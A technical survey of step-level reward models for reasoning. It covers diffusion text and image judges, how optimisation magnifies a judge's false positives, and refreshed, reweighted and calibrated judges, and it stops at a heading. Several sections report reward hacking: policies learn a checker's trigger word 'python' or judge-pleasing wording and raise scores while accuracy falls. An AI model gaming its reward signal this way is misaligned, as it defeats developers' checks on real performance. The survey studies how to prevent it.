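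Ordinary step-level judges work poorly on half-masked text. In *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) inserted step markers into LLaDA's partial answers and rewarded the model with an existing judge based on Mistral-7B. The rewards were unreliable, training became unstable, and the model learned to raise its score without reasoning better. The judge was trained on complete steps in reading order, so the test shows that it transferred poorly to masked text, but not whether training on randomly masked answers would have been enough.

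An image diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it, usually in a compressed representation of the image called a latent. To train a judge for the noisy stages, developers take pairs of finished images that people have compared, add noise to both, and keep the original preference as the label.

Adding noise to finished images approximates recorded states better than randomly masking finished text does. Image generation is designed to reverse the noising process, so an ideal model's intermediate states would have the same distribution as noised versions of its finished images. A text model that reveals its most confident words first doesn't reverse random masking in this way. A real image model still makes errors and takes a limited number of steps, so its states can differ from noised images.

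The labels are a separate problem, because a preference between two finished images may not hold once noise is added. People may have preferred one image for its fine detail, which heavy noise hides, although the other matched the request better. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces LPO, a training method whose judge is itself built from an image diffusion model. In its training set, over 70% of the preferred images scored lower than their rivals on an automatic measure of either beauty or fit to the request. LPO therefore keeps only about a third of the pairs, mostly those where the preferred image was at least nearly as good on every measure. The generator trained with the judge scored 48.4 with this filtering and 45.7 without it on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions.

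Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, kept the labels but made them count for less as noise increases. In their model, DiNa-LRM, the probability that people prefer image A to image B is

Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(2v) ), with v = 2σ² + 0.01

where r is the judge's score, σ is the noise level from 0 to 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A scores 0.5 higher than B, the predicted probability is over 99.9% without noise and about 69% at a noise level of 0.5. The judge therefore doesn't have to produce large differences in score between images that it can hardly make out.

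Averaged over four sets of human preferences, DiNa-LRM chose the preferred image 71.5% of the time, compared with about 62% for LPO's judges. DiNa-LRM had a newer base model and different training data, so the formula explains only part of the gap. Its accuracy was 70.7% with a fixed v and 64.9% when trained without noise, though nearly all of the drop without noise came from one of the four test sets.

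These tests used finished images with noise added again, which is how Liu, Yang and colleagues made the training examples. High accuracy on these tests doesn't establish that the judge would score half-finished images accurately during generation.

LPO uses its judge on states from real sampling runs. At each step, the generator produces four candidates from the same noisy image, and the judge scores them. If the best and worst scores differ by enough, the generator trains to prefer the best candidate. This training raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's GenEval score from 42.6 to 48.4. Training on only the noisiest steps raised it to 48.3, while training on only the least noisy steps lowered it to 40.1. The judge's scores must therefore have been informative about very noisy states that the generator visited.

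The judge, built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, also worked on states from version 2.1, which uses the same image encoder. It raised version 2.1's GenEval score from 48.6 to 56.0. It lowered SDXL's score from 49.4 to 40.9. SDXL encodes images differently, so the same encoded values no longer represented the same picture.

This evidence is indirect because it measures the generator's final images, not the judge's accuracy on intermediate states. None of these papers trains one judge on masked or noised finished outputs and another on recorded states, then compares them on new recorded states. The benefit of recorded states to a judge therefore remains unmeasured for both text and images. Labeling is one obstacle to such a test, because people can't easily say which of two very noisy images is better, and an answer with half its words missing is neither correct nor incorrect.

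### Completing the state first

A developer can avoid judging unfinished states by having the model complete them. *PRISM* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in a search method for diffusion language models. The model fills in every remaining mask in one pass. The same model is then asked to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the completed answer is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. The search starts 16 runs, drops those with low scores, and makes variations of the rest by remasking some uncertain tokens.

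With LLaDA-8B, the search solved 85.3% of GSM8K problems when it narrowed to eight runs. Majority voting over 16 complete runs solved 87.5% but needed about four times as many denoising passes. Dropping runs at random instead of by score gave 81.6%, so the scores contributed 3.7 points. Ordinary language models could also judge the runs, because they received completed text. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy rose to 87.4%, without any training to read masked answers.

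The weakness is at early steps, when the model has to predict most of the answer at once. It predicts each position separately, so it can combine parts of different solutions. If several ways of solving the pens problem are still plausible, it may write "36 − 7 = 15", which belongs to none of them. The judge would be right to reject this completion, but the run might still have reached 29. Because early completions are unstable, Bai and colleagues let all the runs continue for a while before they drop any.

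They checked the scores against a much larger Qwen model's judgments in the first and last rounds of selection. On GSM8K, with the search narrowing to eight runs, the calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.09, but agreement about which runs to keep fell too, from an F1 score of 0.73 to 0.64. The later choices may have been harder because the surviving runs were more alike. The larger model judged the same intermediate completions, so neither figure measures how well the scores predicted the runs' final answers.

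Image judges have the same problem. SPO, an earlier method than LPO, removes all the noise in one step and scores the resulting picture. At high noise levels this picture is blurred, unlike the sharp images its judge was trained on, so SPO leaves out the noisiest quarter of the process. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPO scored 40.5 on GenEval. LPO still scored 44.9 when it left out slightly more of the noisy steps, so SPO's omission of these steps explains less than half of LPO's lead.

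Even if a judge graded every completed answer perfectly, the resulting label could still be wrong for the state. A one-pass completion measures how well the policy does when it must finish the answer in a single pass, but the deployed policy still has many passes left. In those passes it may correct a wrong answer or lose a correct one, as LLaDA did on 9.8% of the MATH-500 problems. PAPO's step rewards have the same mismatch, although they come from a program that checks completions against the known answer, not from a learned judge. When Shao and colleagues used 16 passes for each completion instead of one, accuracy on GSM8K with 128-token answers rose from 73.8% to 75.4%, but training took 44% more computing time.

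Xie and colleagues remove the mismatch by having the current policy generate a full answer from a recorded state. They compare the result with answers generated from the fully masked start, and the difference estimates how much the intervening passes improved the policy's chance of success. They add this reward only to answers that already scored better than average, so that it can't make a wrong answer look good. Both the states and the success probability come from the current policy, but the method requires one additional rollout per answer. The estimate is also noisy. Because it requires a known correct answer, it can supply rewards during training but can't replace a judge on new problems.

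## Search and reinforcement learning with fixed and refreshed judges

Search and reinforcement learning steer a policy towards states that its judge overrates. A judge that scores 95% of the policy's original steps correctly can therefore be wrong about most of the steps that optimisation produces.

### How optimisation multiplies a judge's mistakes

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use the standard solution to this problem to show why overrated steps matter so much. For a state s and a next step y, the optimised policy is

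π*(y|s) = π_ref(y|s) × exp(r(s, y)/β) / Z(s)

where π_ref is the starting policy, r is the judge's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A step's probability grows exponentially with its score.

Suppose that in the pens problem the starting policy writes the correct first step, 3 × 12 = 36, 95% of the time and the misreading, "12 − 7 = 5 pens left in each box", 5% of the time. The judge scores the correct step 0.6 and the misreading 0.9. If any score above 0.5 counts as approval, the judge is wrong on only 5% of the policy's first steps. Optimisation multiplies the odds of the misreading by exp(0.3/β):

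| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Share of first steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 1 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 51% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 96% |

The judge's error rate on the policy's first steps rises by the same amounts, although the judge hasn't changed. Scoring a correct step too low does much less damage. If the rare step were a correct alternative that the judge scored 0.3 too low, its share would fall from 5% to about 0.3% at β = 0.1, and the policy would still write correct steps.

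Best-of-N selection has the same asymmetry. Agrawal and colleagues consider a judge that accepts or rejects whole solutions and never rejects a correct one. If a share p of the policy's solutions is correct and the judge accepts a share a of the wrong ones, the accuracy of the selected solution approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

as N grows. On a hard problem with p = 0.05 and a = 0.1, the judge is right about 90.5% of the solutions, but the selected solution is correct only 34.5% of the time. Drawing more samples can't raise this limit. A judge that rejects half of the correct solutions but accepts no wrong ones has no such limit, and with 200 samples it has a 99% chance of finding a correct solution it accepts.

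Agrawal and colleagues' conclusion that false negatives only slow selection down holds only when there are no false positives. If a judge that accepts a tenth of the wrong solutions also rejects half of the correct ones, the limit in this example drops from 34.5% to 21%. Graded scores can make things worse, because selection then favours the most overrated solution instead of choosing at random among the accepted ones.

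False positives are common. On PRMBench, the benchmark of injected errors, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected only about 4% of the correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues partly blame the training data, since 73.1% of the step labels in PRM800K are positive. They retrained the judge on pairs of steps that follow the same prefix, one correct and one wrong, so that it learned to score the correct step higher. They made some of the wrong steps synthetically by moving later steps from the same solution to an earlier position. In the pens problem, "36 − 7 = 29" would be a wrong first step because nothing has yet established the 36.

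This lowered the false positive rate on PRMBench to 47.1% but raised the false negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. Little of the benefit carried over to the natural errors in ProcessBench. The retrained judge located slightly more errors there, but it approved only 72.6% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, down from 85.5%, and its average F1 score fell from about 73 to 72. It still gave better results than the original judge in beam search and best-of-N, including with a Llama policy, so the F1 score may be a poor guide to how well a judge withstands optimisation.

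### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

A high false positive rate is not always disastrous. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward signals and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors.

Random errors mostly slow learning. If a checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share g of correct ones, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by 1 − f − g. With f = g = 0.4, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.2, but correct answers still earn more on average. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen2.5-7B policy still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception and collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

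Errors with a trigger are far more dangerous. When researchers made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write it, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. In the same experiments, the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. How far accuracy fell depended on how often the policy wrote the trigger at the start and how much reward it gained by doing so.

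For a step-level judge, this makes a blind spot for natural errors worse than an equally large blind spot for errors no policy writes. If a policy already misreads the pens problem 5% of the time and the judge approves the misreading, the policy will soon be rewarded for it, but it can't be rewarded for a strange mistake it never samples. Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of blind spot.

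Most of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed concern final-answer checkers or judges of whole responses, and 44 of the 46 that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Two cases involve step-level judges. In the first, researchers trained a policy against a judge and then rephrased the policy's solutions, which removed 43% of the gain in reward. The policy had evidently learned wording that raised the judge's scores. The same judge had resisted adversarial attacks before the policy was trained against it, so resisting such attacks doesn't guarantee that a judge will withstand reinforcement learning.

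In the second case, a judge's scores replaced the usual reward for a correct answer, and GSM8K accuracy for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. More recently, Agrawal and colleagues reported that a policy trained with their retrained judge reached 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% with the original judge. The two 31.2% figures are identical to two decimal places, and the two papers share authors, so they probably come from the same run. If so, the policy lost less accuracy with the retrained judge but was still far worse than before training.

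### How an implicit judge learns from final answers

Retraining the judge on the policy's latest solutions should expose the errors the policy has started to exploit. The main obstacle is that paying people to label new steps after every policy update is impractical. Implicit judges avoid this by learning step scores from final answers alone.

An implicit judge is a language model that developers compare with a fixed reference model. As *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows, the score of a whole solution can be written as

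r(y) = β × log[ π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where π_φ is the judge and π_ref the reference. Here β only sets the scale. Training raises this score for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the others. Because a solution's probability is a product over its tokens, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Adding up the terms within a step gives the step's score. If the judge assigns "12 − 7 = 5 pens left in each box" half the probability that the reference does, the step scores β × log(1/2), which is negative. Adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* brought no further improvement.

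Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used such a judge in their method PRIME. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the final answers, or runs tests if the task is to write code.
3. The method discards problems that were too easy or too hard for the policy.
4. The judge scores every token and then trains on the same solutions and their results.
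5. The policy trains on the judge's scores combined with the checked results.

Each round refreshes the judge's states and the labels without extra rollouts. The policy was Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 240 steps, its average score over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks was 41.0%, compared with 36.9% when it trained on final results alone.

That comparison measures the value of having a refreshed judge versus having none. To test the effect of refreshing, Cui and colleagues trained a judge called EurusPRM on 500,000 solutions by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They then ran reinforcement learning twice, once with EurusPRM fixed and once with it learning from every batch. They measured each judge's accuracy by checking whether it scored correct solutions above wrong ones in pairs. The fixed judge started out accurate but gradually became less so, while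 the refreshed judge improved. The policy trained with the refreshed judge also did better than the one trained with the fixed judge.

This is the cleanest comparison of the two approaches, because both runs began with the same judge. It doesn't show whether the refreshed judge became better at locating mistakes, since the accuracy test used whole solutions. The states and labels also changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

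A third judge did best. It started as a copy of the policy with no judge training and learned only from the policy's own solutions. Cui and colleagues suggest that starting the judge and policy from the same model reduces the mismatch between them. But they had built EurusPRM from that model too, so a shared starting point can't explain why the third judge did better. Training on half a million solutions by other models seems to have left EurusPRM with biases that later updates didn't fully correct.

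Work on judges of whole responses provides some evidence for using the same base model for the judge and the policy. RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark by Malik and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning worked less well when the two came from different model families, even if the judge scored highly on the benchmark. It did not test whether this also holds for step-level judges.

### Retraining the judge in rounds

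A judge can also stay fixed for a while and then be replaced. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) tested this with AgentPRM on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Both the policy and the judge were versions of Llama-3.2-3B.

In each round, the current policy played 10,000 games. The label for an action was the average result of all the games in which the policy took that action in the same state, so it estimated the current policy's chance of success. Choudhury trained a judge on these labels, then trained the policy to take actions with high scores while staying close to the policy that had played the games. Over three rounds, the success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. The last gain is only about three tasks out of 134.

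Within each round, success levelled off as the policy began to exploit the judge, and a new judge allowed further progress. In a longer run against one fixed judge, success began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the judge's average score kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect the problem with several judges trained on different parts of the data, but all of their scores rose too. They had probably learned similar mistakes, because all the data came from the same policy.

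These experiments don't fully isolate the benefit of new judges, since every round also gave the policy more training. But the decline against the fixed judge suggests that more training alone wouldn't have produced the later gains. Microsoft's rStar-Math (2025), which improved a small mathematics model over four rounds, has a similar limitation because it retrained the policy and the judge together and also used search to produce better training solutions.

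Fresh data can be too scarce to be useful. With labels from 10,000 games, one of Choudhury's training runs fell from 64% success to 32% before recovering. Training became stable when half of each label came from the advantage under a separate reference policy, estimated from 70,000 of that policy's games. The trained policy reached 82% success, although the reference policy reached only 65%. Labels that described another policy helped because they were much less noisy. This also fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that a well-chosen prover can give better rewards than the policy's own chances of success.

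How often the judge needs replacing depends on how quickly the policy finds the judge's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers periodically switched from a faulty checker to a correct one. Using the correct checker every 10 steps was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

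Retraining judges on their known errors doesn't fix them permanently either. Another team retrained judges of whole responses on the meaningless tokens that had fooled them. The average number of false positives during reinforcement learning fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found tokens that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### When fresh data makes a judge worse

The policy's own solutions can be a badly unbalanced training set. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, a judge can be right about 90% of the solutions by approving everything. If the policy almost always fails, the judge can learn to reject everything.

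This happened during the development of TANGO, described in *RL Tango* (2025). TANGO alternates between training a policy and a judge, both language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judge writes a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution, but it is rewarded only for the final verdict, which a program checks against the known answer. Early in training most solutions were wrong, and the judge quickly learned to call every solution incorrect. Giving more weight to whichever kind of solution was rarer, correct or incorrect, fixed this.

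With this correction, TANGO improved average results on five competition-level benchmarks by 25.5% compared with training on final answers alone, and it also outperformed PRIME. Its judge set a new record on ProcessBench for a model of its size, without step labels in training. However, rewarding the judge for its final verdict teaches it about steps only indirectly. A judge that rejects the 15-pen solution by blaming "3 × 5 = 15" earns the same reward as one that finds the real mistake, the earlier misreading.

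Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, compared fixed and refreshed implicit judges while training Llama-3.2-1B. Updating the judge on the policy's latest solutions without other changes was worse than leaving it fixed. The judge's accuracy fell almost to chance, and so did the quality of its rewards. Two changes made refreshing better than a fixed judge. The first adjusts the score needed for approval according to the problem's difficulty, and the second gives unexpected results more weight. On a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, each correct solution gets a weight of 0.1 and each wrong one 0.9, so the two groups count equally in total.

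PRIME avoids some of this trouble by discarding problems that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. How well a refreshed judge works therefore depends on which of the policy's solutions it trains on, how much weight each one gets, and how recent they are.

### The mismatch inside implicit judges

Gao and colleagues also found a weakness that refreshing doesn't address. An implicit judge's training constrains only the total score for a finished solution, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of the solution's individual parts. If a correct two-step solution should have a total of 2, the judge can score the steps 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. Both satisfy the training objective, but the second would penalize a correct step. The judge may also place most of the score on formatting that happens to be common in successful solutions.

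Their alternative, IPVRM, trains the judge on every prefix of a solution, giving each prefix the label of the solution's final answer. The same accurate opening sentence would be labelled 0 in the 15-pen solution and 1 in a solution that reached 29. Over many solutions, the average label for a prefix approaches the policy's probability of success from that prefix. A step's reward is the change in the judge's score when that step is added to the prefix.

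The table compares this method with an ordinary implicit judge. The ProcessBench columns give F1 scores, and the best-of-N figures are averages over two mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | ProcessBench, ordinary | ProcessBench, prefixes | Best-of-N, ordinary | Best-of-N, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
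| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3% | 20.7% |

The two judges usually performed almost equally well on the best-of-N solutions, which came from the same policies as the training data. The ProcessBench solutions had a different format, without the labelled actions that these policies had learned to write. Gao and colleagues see this as evidence that ordinary implicit judges rely on format and perform poorly when it changes. However, the tests also measure different abilities. Ranking complete solutions uses the total score, which both methods train, while finding an error requires reliable scores for the parts of a solution.

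The new judge also led to better policies. With the same reinforcement learning method on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the ordinary implicit judge with the new one raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 14.7% to 15.4%, and balancing the updates raised it to 16.7%. However, the scores for individual tokens remained weak predictors, with a correlation of only 0.02 with the result of a single rollout. They are therefore useful for adjusting a policy but aren't reliable estimates of how much each token contributed.

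A judge trained on prefix labels needs refreshing even if the policy keeps visiting the same states, because those labels reflect the current policy's chance of success.

For agents, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains an implicit judge on pairs of trajectories for the same task. This requires knowing only which trajectory went better, whereas the paper describes PRIME as limited to tasks with a simple pass or fail. The reference model is the policy before its latest update, so it changes during training along with the data. The method still mathematically determines only the sum of the step scores, so it is open to Gao and colleagues' objection.

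### Replacing the judge with rollouts

If an automatic check is available, a developer can do without the learned judge. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) computes Monte Carlo labels for the states in the policy's latest solutions, using the policy itself as the completer. It then rewards each step by the change in label from one state to the next, rather than training a judge on the labels.

This removes both the state mismatch and the label mismatch, because the current policy both visits the states and completes them. The policy has no learned score to exploit, although it can still exploit a faulty answer checker. The estimates are noisy, but they don't systematically favour particular wording.

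The drawback is the amount of text the policy must write. For a ten-step solution, sampling eight rollouts from each of the nine states between steps produces 72 continuations. These cover half of the solution on average, so estimating the rewards takes about as much text as 36 complete solutions. Cui and colleagues estimate that such methods need roughly ten times as many rollouts as sampling only complete solutions, and consider this too many for large-scale training.

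Total training time also depends on the number of updates. Kazemnejad and colleagues reported that VinePPO matched ordinary PPO's results in less total time because its better estimates let it use fewer updates. Refreshing a judge takes less compute when the judge can learn from solutions the policy has already written, as in PRIME. A refreshed judge can also guide search on a new problem, which rollouts can't do without a known answer.

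### Failures that familiar states don't prevent

Training can collapse because of how it combines the judge's scores, even if the judge has seen the right states. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by adding up the rewards that follow it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that PURE, a method published in 2025, is based on the argument that this sum magnifies the judge's errors and lets the policy exploit steps with undeservedly high scores. PURE instead values a step by the lowest future reward.

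Training a judge on better states may not help if solutions are then ranked by the sum of their step scores. Suppose the judge gives the four steps of a correct solution 0.7 each, for a total of 2.8, and the steps of a wrong solution 1, 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 3. The judge gave the mistake the lowest possible score, but the wrong solution still has the higher total. Using the minimum step score instead gives 0.7 for the correct solution and 0 for the wrong one. However, a single unfairly low score can then make a good solution rank below a wrong one, and the minimum doesn't help if the judge misses the only mistake.

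DeepSeek chose not to use step-level judges for DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model. The company gave three reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, hard to determine whether a step is correct, and hard to prevent a policy from exploiting a learned judge without repeatedly retraining the judge, which takes a lot of compute. Only the last reason concerns the match between the judge and the policy. Cui and colleagues saw similar obstacles and designed PRIME partly to address them. PRIME scores tokens, so nobody has to define a step, and it learns from results that training already collects. But R1's success with rewards for final answers shows that strong reasoning doesn't require a step-level judge.

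VeriGate, a method that Gupta and Joshi review, combines a step-level judge with final-answer rewards more cautiously. It uses the judge only when all of the policy's attempts at a problem fail. The final-answer rewards then don't distinguish between the attempts, so even rough judgments of the steps can help. When at least one attempt succeeds, the judge doesn't affect the reward, so the policy can't gain by exploiting it. This avoided the exploitation that occurred when the judge supplied the whole reward.

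The refreshed judges described so far all depend on a program that checks results, which seriously restricts their use for essays, research plans and most proofs. Expert examples can substitute for such a program. Choudhury's InversePRM trains a judge to distinguish an expert's actions from those of the current and earlier policies, much as DAgger does. With 10,000 demonstrations from a stronger model, success on ALFWorld rose from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, without any reward for completing the task. Training treats all of the policy's actions as negative examples, even the good ones, so the judge's scores become less informative as the policy approaches the expert.

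Having the policy grade itself is riskier. Gupta and Joshi describe training runs that treated the policy's most common answer as correct. This helped on small sets of problems, but in longer runs on large datasets the policy became more confident in its existing answers and eventually got worse. In one study, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented this collapse if researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

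DeepSeek's later work shows how a judge might keep up with a policy when there is no answer to check. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had graded, and added a check on whether the flaws it reported were real. The verifier then supplied the reward for training the proof writer. As the writer improved, its proofs became harder to grade, so DeepSeek ran many verification attempts on each one and used the combined results to train the next verifier.

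This replaces the human labels with more computation, while the training states still come from the current policy. Repeated attempts can correct mistakes that the verifier makes occasionally but not those it makes every time, and the consistent mistakes are the ones a policy can most easily learn to exploit. The verifier also grades whole proofs, so a developer who wanted to reward each step would still have to find where a rejected proof went wrong.

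## Reweighting old data and recalibrating scores

Refreshing a judge requires new solutions from the current policy and a way to label them. If people do the labeling, a developer may be able to pay for only one round. A cheaper option is to change how much each old example counts in training, which addresses unfamiliar states. Another is to keep the judge and adjust its scores, which mainly addresses labels that describe another policy's chance of success.

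### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied importance weights to judges of whole responses. Their training data are comparisons. The starting policy writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. For responses a and b, the weight is

w = [π_new(a) × π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)]

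If reinforcement learning has doubled the probability of one response in a pair and tripled the other's, the pair counts six times as much as before. The annotator's choice doesn't affect this weight because a preference between two texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

The weights matter most when a judge is too limited to be right about every response, because they shift its errors toward responses the policy no longer writes. In a toy problem with a very small judge, training with the weights brought the policy close to the best possible reward in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

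Reweighting after every policy update would be too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues retrained the judge after every 100,000 training samples, for two or three rounds. In each round, they also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one. A larger reward model labelled the pairs and judged the final responses in place of human annotators. The table shows how often this model scored the trained policy's response higher than the reference response in the dataset.

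| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Much of this gain probably came from moving the reference for the KL penalty rather than from the weights. In a single-run ablation on summaries, moving the reference while keeping the original judge raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method, which also retrains the judges, reached 71.7%, about 4 points higher.

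Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to limit their variance, which made them almost equal. A pair that had become a million times more likely got a weight of about 1.014. The ablation did not include a judge retrained with equal weights, so some of the remaining 4 points could come from replacing a judge whose mistakes the policy had learned to exploit with one that made different mistakes.

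### Reweighting steps

A step-level judge would need a separate weight for each prefix, and these weights vary more as a solution gets longer. The reweighted data would therefore be much less informative about how the new policy finishes its solutions than about how it begins them.

The formula carries over to labels for step correctness. It carries over only partly to Monte Carlo labels, because reweighting would correct the mix of states but the scores would still estimate the old completer's chance of success.

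Reweighting also can't supply examples that the dataset lacks. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it could in theory write anything another policy writes, but a finite sample of its solutions may contain few or no examples of a given mistake. Suppose the misreading "5 pens left in each box" appears in 3 of 100,000 solutions in the dataset and in 5% of the new policy's. Each of the three examples then needs a weight of about 1,700, and one wrong label among them would badly distort what the judge learns about this mistake.

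### Adapting to unlabelled outputs

Developers can't calculate importance weights for errors that people inserted by hand. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use unlabelled outputs from the new source instead. Their method, DIAL, adds two outputs to a language model, a reward and a critic, and repeats three steps:

1. The critic learns to tell the labelled old outputs from the unlabelled new ones, using the model's internal representations.
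2. The model changes those representations to make the two sets harder to tell apart.
3. The reward output learns people's preferences from the labelled set.

If the two sets become indistinguishable, a reward learned on one should also work on the other. Wu and Choudhury prove that

error on new outputs ≤ error on old outputs + (K/2) × W

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of rearranging one distribution into the other, and K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar outputs. The bound assumes that one true reward applies to both sets.

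Adaptation helped moderately in most tests. It raised the average accuracy of a judge trained on English preferences from 62.1% to 66.1% on Korean, Thai and Chinese text. Adapting from short fragments of student essays to complete essays, a larger shift, was much harder. The rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56, while judges trained on labelled essays reached about 0.86.

They also tried DIAL during reinforcement learning, on prompts where the policy had to decide whether to comply or refuse. After each round of policy training, they adapted the judge to the policy's latest responses without labelling them. The policy learned faster than with a fixed judge and did better on held-out prompts. This use comes closest to refreshing a step-level judge, but the task was narrow and the judge scored whole responses.

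Step-level data raises a further problem because the proportion of wrong steps often differs between the two sources. Suppose half of the training steps are wrong, as in FoVer's dataset, but only 5% of the policy's steps are. If the representations match perfectly and the judge separates the training steps perfectly, it will reject half of the policy's steps. At least 45% of all the policy's steps will then be correct but rejected. A developer could reduce these false rejections by first making errors equally common in both sets, but that requires an estimate of the policy's error rate.

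Wu and Choudhury acknowledge the related danger that the model may learn a shortcut that aligns the two sets by pairing the wrong groups. They also warn that training against a critic can be unstable.

### How much judges overestimate success

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured how well judges' scores predict whether a particular policy will succeed. They had six policies write solutions, then had each policy complete prefixes of its own solutions eight times each. They grouped similar scores and averaged the gap between each group's mean score and its actual success rate. The table shows this average, called the expected calibration error, for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after a correction described below.

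| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The judge's errors were mostly overestimates. On MATH500 they were larger for the weaker model in each pair, and for most policies they were much larger on the harder AIME problems. But the two reasoning models had the largest errors on AIME, even though one of them, R1-Qwen-7B, solved more of the problems than any other policy, so weakness can't fully explain the errors. The reasoning models' long exploratory solutions may also have been unfamiliar to the judge.

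Part of the gap comes from how developers interpret the score, not from a fault in the judge. Zhang and colleagues built the judge to assess the current step, so a high score for a correct step is an overestimate only if a developer reads it as a policy's chance of success.

Qiao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a weaker policy is enough to cause overestimation. They tested their judge on two different sets of problems, both of a kind familiar to it. On the first set, which was held out, its errors against the original rollout labels were centred near zero. On the second, where a model with only 2 billion parameters completed the prefixes, its scores were too high on average.

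### Why overestimates waste samples

A score that is too high matters when developers use it to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, Park and colleagues calculate the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success as

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

With C = 0.99, this gives 3 samples if p = 0.8 and 13 if p = 0.3. If the judge predicts 0.8 when the policy's true chance is 0.3, the developer draws 3 samples and has only a 66% chance of getting at least one correct answer.

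In their experiment, the judge set the number of samples from the question alone, up to a maximum of 64. Without calibration, it allotted about one sample per MATH500 question for every policy, because a score for the question contains no information about which policy will answer it. Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8% of the problems this way, barely more than its 22.6% with a single attempt. With calibrated scores, Llama-3.2-1B used 64% of the maximum budget and solved 46.2%, close to its 47.6% with all 64 samples. Qwen2.5-7B used 23% of the budget and solved 83.7%, compared with 85.4% with all 64.

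### Calibrating with the policy's own rollouts

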